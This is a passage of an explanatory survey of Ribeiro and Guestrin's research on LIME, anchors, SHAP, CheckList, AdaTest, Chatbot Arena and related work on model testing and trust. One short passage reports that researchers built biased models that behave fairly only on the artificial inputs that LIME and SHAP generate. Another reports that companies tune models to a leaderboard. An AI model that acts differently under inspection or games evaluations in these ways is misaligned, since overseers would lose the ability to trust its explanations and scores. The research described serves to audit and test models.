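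In another test, workers read the explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, its accuracy on the web pages had risen from 57% to 74%.

In the best-known study, "Husky vs Wolf", Ribeiro deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, two of which were wrong because the husky was in snow and the wolf was not. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis for its predictions. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction. Afterwards, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. No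 comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change.

### Anchors

LIME doesn't indicate which other inputs its weights apply to, as the "not bad" example shows. In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a second kind of explanation, the anchor, which is an if-then rule. For the same review, the rule might be that if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive, whatever the other words are.

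A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies it and

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ,

where z is a randomly altered version of x and Ribeiro sets τ to 0.95. The coverage of A is the probability that a random z satisfies it at all. Among rules that are precise enough, the best is the one with the widest coverage.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. There are too many possible versions of x to compute a rule's precision exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from samples. It uses most of the samples to distinguish between rules with similar precision, using upper and lower confidence bounds much as Krause's GP-UCB uses an upper one. It accepts a rule only when the lower bound on its precision exceeds τ. At each step it keeps the ten most promising rules, so one poor early choice does not spoil the result. It also drops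 any rule with less coverage than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage.

In a study with 26 students, Ribeiro tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. The models estimated people's incomes, predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested, and answered questions about two images. Participants could say "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. The table shows the share of their predictions that were correct after one explanation. It also shows how often they made a prediction and how long they took, both averaged over the four tasks.

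| Explanation | Income | Re-arrest | Image 1 | Image 2 | Answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 53% | 25 |
| LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% | 68% | 18 |
| Anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% | 32% | 9 |

People with anchors were usually right but answered less than half as often as people with LIME. Only the first two tasks included a second explanation. After seeing it, LIME users were slightly more accurate than anchor users on income (89.9% against 87.4%), but on re-arrest their accuracy fell to 72.9%, against 95.8% with anchors.

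Anchors work badly for borderline cases. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro recommends LIME in such cases. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input, although this should be rare. For complex outputs like translations, an anchor explains only one feature at a time, such as why a particular word appears.

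### SHAP and the reliability of explanations

The most influential method related to LIME, SHAP, also came from the University of Washington. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017. Lundberg was Lee's doctoral student, not Guestrin's, but Ribeiro thanks Lundberg in the thesis as a great friend who always gave useful feedback. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They argued for using Shapley values, a concept from game theory, as those numbers. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. LIME's regression produces these values when a particular set of weights replaces its distance weights. XGBoost can now calculate SHAP values for its predictions, so many people who use boosted trees first encounter this kind of explanation there.

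In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" to an empty text changes the output from 0.5 to 0.1, and adding it after "not" changes the output from 0.5 to 0.8. These changes of −0.4 and +0.3 average −0.05, so SHAP counts "bad" slightly against a positive prediction, whereas LIME counted it in favour. Both numbers are valid, and they differ because LIME gave most weight to small changes to the review, while SHAP gives the empty text much more weight than LIME did.

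Critics of LIME object to this dependence on the neighbourhood. With a σ so large that all four versions had equal weight, LIME would also give "bad" −0.05. Random sampling adds more variation, because two runs delete different words. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, and drawing more samples can reduce the noise, but it does not help a user choose σ. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. This reveals a bad fit but does not show which neighbourhood a user should care about.

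SHAP has a different weakness. Suppose the model's output for the empty text were 0.3 instead of 0.5, with everything else unchanged. The SHAP value of "bad" would go from −0.05 to +0.05, while LIME's weight would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, for flexible models such as neural networks, two models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still receive the same SHAP value for a feature. Someone who sees only that value is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output.

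The theorem covers methods whose scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so it applies to SHAP but not to LIME. In experiments, LIME and other local methods could do better than SHAP on simple tables, but all of the methods performed close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question first, then varying the relevant feature and running the model many times. This advice still treats the model as a black box, so it counts against all-purpose scores more than against Ribeiro's case for model-agnostic methods.

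Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. In 2020 a group that included Singh built biased models that gave unbiased predictions on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.

Ribeiro later helped to test whether explanations find hidden flaws when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues altered photographs of birds with artefacts such as watermarks, blurring or a change of hue. They assigned the species labels at random and added the artefact to only one class, so a model could score well only by using the artefact. A correct explanation should place nearly all its weight on the altered area. None of the five methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, did so consistently. SHAP did best, but when the altered area filled 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the weight on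 average, compared with 40% for a random explanation. No method reliably found the faint artefacts, which people are most likely to miss and which are harder to detect than snow behind a wolf. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to first try a method on a model with a known flaw.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the whole approach for decisions such as bail. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so every simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict re-offending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal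 history, so it could matter in the linear model even if COMPAS does not use it.

LIME is less prone to this error because it changes the features of one input and runs the real model again. If the model ignores race, changing race has no effect. Rudin's other argument is harder to answer. On tables with meaningful columns, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-offending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that a readable model may be preferable when it is equally accurate. They doubted that this could happen for text, where the vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules. The two sides therefore disagree less about bail decisions than about how accurate readable models can be on text and images.

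Even a faithful explanation may not lead to better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations also brought no significant gain on book reviews or on a third task, law-school admission questions with explanations written by a person. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

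This result is about whether to accept a single prediction, whereas the husky and newsgroup studies were about judging a whole model. The evidence for LIME is considerably better for judging a whole model, at least when a person can recognise the model's flaw.

### Language models

LIME's basic method also works on language models that write answers. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, shows which sentences in a set of documents a model relied on. It deletes random sentences, measures how likely the model still is to give the same answer, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, presented in 2025 by Lucas Monteiro Paes and colleagues, adapts both LIME and SHAP to tasks such as summarising. Because running the model on every altered copy takes a lot of computation, their method scores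 large passages first and examines only the important ones word by word.

Research on networks' internal workings, often called mechanistic interpretability, looks for the components and steps that produce an answer and so, unlike LIME, requires access to the model's internals. LIME can show that deleting a word changes the output, but not how the network used that word.

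## From explaining models to testing them, from 2018

From 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin turned to finding systematic faults in models, which they still treated as black boxes. LIME and anchors explain a prediction that someone has already chosen, but they don't help a developer find the predictions that need attention. Average accuracy is little help either. A model that is right 95% of the time may make its errors at random, or it may fail on nearly every sentence with a double negative. Wordings that are rare in the test data barely affect the score, even if customers use them every day.

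### Rewordings and contradictions

Ribeiro's thesis describes a model that answers questions about photographs. The model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question used the British spelling, "colour". A semantically equivalent adversarial rule is a search-and-replace rule that causes many such errors without changing the sentences' meaning.

To find these rules, a program translates each sentence into Portuguese and French and back, which produces many paraphrases and a score for how well each one preserves the meaning. It keeps the paraphrases that turn a right answer into a wrong one and generalises the edits into rules, such as replacing "What" before a noun with "Which". It discards rules that preserve the meaning in fewer than 90% of cases, then uses the greedy algorithm for submodular functions to select a small set that causes as many errors as possible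 with little overlap. A person then rejects any rule that changes the meaning.

Replacing "What" with "Which" made a model that answered questions about photographs get 3.9% of its previously correct answers wrong. Ending the question with two question marks made another model, which answered questions about a passage of text, get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong.

Ribeiro asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write such rules, and then to vet 20 automatic ones. The handwritten rules turned 3.0% of correct answers about photographs and 3.3% of correct judgements of film reviews into wrong ones. The automatic rules that the same people accepted did this to 14.2% and 10.9%. Vetting took about 10 minutes for photographs and 5 for reviews, compared with about 17 and 13 for writing. The vetting was necessary, because on average people accepted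 fewer than 9 of the 20 rules for photographs. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which produced sensible questions like "What is in the background?" but also nonsensical ones like "What is in?"

Ribeiro then applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. The photograph model's error rate on reworded questions fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and the review model's error rate on reworded reviews fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Because the retraining and the test used the same rules, the experiment provides little evidence about how the models would handle other rewordings.

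A model can also contradict itself when it answers different questions. One model counted six jets in a photograph and then answered "no" to "Are there 6 jets?" Ribeiro's measure of this, implication consistency, uses pairs of questions in which the right answer to the first settles the answer to the second:

consistency = pairs with both answers right ÷ pairs with the first answer right.

If a photograph shows two birds, for example, the model should answer yes when asked whether there are two birds or whether there are any birds, and no when asked whether there are three. Ribeiro wrote rules to generate such questions automatically, and crowd workers agreed with the expected answers 98% of the time.

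The leading model of early 2018, which had a special component for counting, scored 76.2% on one standard set of questions about photographs and 70.2% on a newer version. On the newer set it gave the right number 40.6% of the time, compared with 24.4% for an earlier model without the component. But when a question suggested a wrong number, taken from a similar photograph, it correctly answered "no" only 38.6% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the earlier model. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is rough. Ribeiro explains that the models learned to produce numbers but not to interpret them because about 13% of the answers in the data contained a number, while only 0.3% of the questions did.

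### CheckList

Each of these methods tests for one kind of fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh (2020) proposed a general procedure called CheckList. It borrows behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without reading its code. The paper won the best-paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

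The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are abilities that most language tasks require. The suggested list has ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, coping with typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic. The columns are three types of test. Here is one of each for Google's 2019 service for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

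- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. To test negation, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and the software fills it in to make sentences like "I didn't love the food", which should count as negative. Google's service failed on 76.4% of them.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about a flight should leave the judgement as it was. Changing place names altered 20.8% of the judgements.
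- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make it more positive. Adding such phrases raised the score noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

A template with five negations, four verbs and ten things produces 200 sentences, and a language model can suggest words to fill the gaps. The second and third types of test only compare the model's outputs before and after the change, so they need no correct labels and testers can run them on any collection of real text.

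Ribeiro and colleagues tested services from three companies, along with RoBERTa, a research model they had trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
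| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 11.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |

These figures show that a commercial product could fail almost completely on a common type of sentence. They don't estimate how often the services were wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates. RoBERTa, the research model, did better than all three services on nearly every test that did not require a "neutral" answer, although its sentiment training used only film reviews and the companies advertised their services for social media.

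The method also exposed a gender bias in a model that answers questions about a short text. Given sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries, it wrongly chose the woman more often than the man.

Two studies examined whether CheckList helps model developers. In the first, the team behind Microsoft's service spent about five hours with the researchers. The team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown faults, even though it already had tests for negation. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, the researchers helped write the code, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft at the time.

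The second study was better controlled. Eighteen people with some training in language processing had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no help, six got the list of abilities, and six got both the list and the templates. Participants in these groups wrote an average of 5.8, 10.2 and 13.5 tests, and found 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Most of the benefit therefore came from the list, which needs no software. The templates mainly increased the number of examples per test, from 5 to 198. The groups were small, but another person who rated the severity of the faults reached nearly the same totals.

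These failure rates are out of date, because language models have improved enormously since 2020. The approach is still in use, but it has had to change. CheckList could compare a model's label with the right one, whereas a chatbot can word a good answer in countless ways and may answer differently the next time. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) cites CheckList as a forerunner and recommends combining fixed rules, reference answers, human review and repeated runs. It also uses a second language model as a judge, but only as one check among several, since such judges tend to favour longer answers and can be influenced by the order of the answers. The word "checklist" has also acquired another meaning. In *AutoChecklist* (2026), it is a list of criteria that a language model writes and a judging model uses to score an answer.

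### Adaptive Testing

People have to think of the tests in CheckList, and passing them proves little about cases that nobody thought of. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial services correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but said this showed only that the services were not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) gave stronger evidence of the problem. In the CheckList study, Microsoft's service had failed only 4% of a set of tests that included clearly positive sentences. People using the new method soon found that the service classified "I really liked this place" correctly but classified "I really like this place" as neutral.

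Their method, AdaTest, uses a language model to propose the tests. The user begins with a few examples on one topic. The language model, originally GPT-3, is prompted with about seven of them and writes dozens more. The program runs these on the model under test and shows the user the ones that model fails or nearly fails. The user keeps the valid ones as examples for the next round, so the proposals move towards the tested model's weaknesses. One user started with "This is not good", which the service rated as having no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service rated 94% likely to be positive.

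Ten experts found about five times as many faults per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system would flag as toxic, and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as without it. But they always used AdaTest second, when they had already learned something about the system. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold gain.

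A person still has to decide which tests are valid, and it matters who that person is. In one study, 12 progressives and 12 conservatives each wrote statements for both sides. Other people from each side then judged whether they might post the statements written for their side. They approved those written by an opponent half as often as those written by someone on their own side.

AdaTest also helps with repairs, which often create new faults. One model, retrained to stop calling neutral statements about immigration negative, began to call "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore repeat the search for faults after every repair. A team at a large software company had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to improve a program that finds tasks in emails. This had raised its score on new data from 51 to 66 out of 100, using a measure that combines missed tasks and false alarms.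 A few hours with AdaTest raised the original program's score to 77.

Guestrin is not an author of the AdaTest paper, although Ribeiro and Lundberg thank Guestrin for feedback. Ribeiro is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

### Chatbot Arena

For all of these tests, someone must specify what the model should do, which is difficult for open-ended requests such as planning a holiday or writing a poem. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, people instead choose which of two answers they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Chatbot Arena*. The paper's eleven authors, most of them at Berkeley, include Gonzalez but not Guestrin.

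A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models they were. Simply counting wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength ξ such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)),

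and chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four. The odds multiply, 3 × 3 = 9, so the method predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if the two have never met. The site shows the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The paper also proposes showing voters the pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. The eleventh vote on a pair narrows the margin of error by about 5%, while the 1,001st narrows it by only 0.05%. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes they checked agreed well with experts' judgements.

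As the leaderboard became important to AI companies, they had more reason to tailor their models to it. Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes and made three main criticisms:

- Some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.
- Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, on a separate test built from Arena questions.
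- The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make the scores unreliable, because the statistical method needs models to share opponents.

Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, as the project is now called, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, raising a 50% win rate to 51.6%, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that the separate test used a language model as the judge instead of human voters. Finally, it put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Those two figures differ largely because the critics counted models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source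 ones. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

Fresh votes remove the part of a high score that is due to luck, as Arena says, but not the advantage of a version that pleases voters without being more useful. A company that tests 27 versions can find out which style voters like. Meta's high-ranking entry in April 2025 was a special chat version, different from the model it released. Arena promised to mark retired models. It also promised to call a score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. It did not adopt the critics' main proposal, which was to publish every score, including those of versions that companies never release.

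Arena has since become a large business. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena now also measures factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks, and it has released an "Alignment Index" of how far models depart from human values in real use. Its evaluation customers include AI developers, so it earns money from companies that it ranks.

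*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the votes as data to study how people's standards change. This is possible because people kept judging many of the models for months while those models stayed the same.

### Guestrin's students at Stanford

Guestrin's recent students have continued to study whether people can trust a model they cannot inspect. He co-authored all the papers below, some of them with other senior authors.

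In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Guestrin developed a test that customers can use to check whether an online service is running the model it advertises. A provider might save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which can change its answers. The test sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Because both answer partly at random, it collects several answers from each and checks whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. With about ten answers per prompt, it typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be cost-cutting, a deliberate adjustment or a mistake.

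Theodora Worledge, Guestrin and three co-authors distinguished two meanings of "attribution" in 2023. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports a model's output, as a citation does. Contributive attribution finds the training data that caused the output. The two can differ, since a model may repeat a false claim from its training data that no reliable source supports. In 2024 Worledge, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Guestrin reported that as systems moved from quoting sources to generating their own wording, people found the answers up to 200% more useful. However, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and checking a citation took up to three times as long.

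Liana Patel's DeepScholar-Bench, from 2025, tests systems that search for research papers and summarise them. Each system must write the "related work" section of a recent paper, and the benchmark scores how well the system finds the important sources, covers the key facts and supports its claims with citations. It draws on new papers as they appear, so the answers are less likely to be in the systems' training data. In the first published results, from August 2025, no system scored above 19% on all the measures, though newer systems may well do better.
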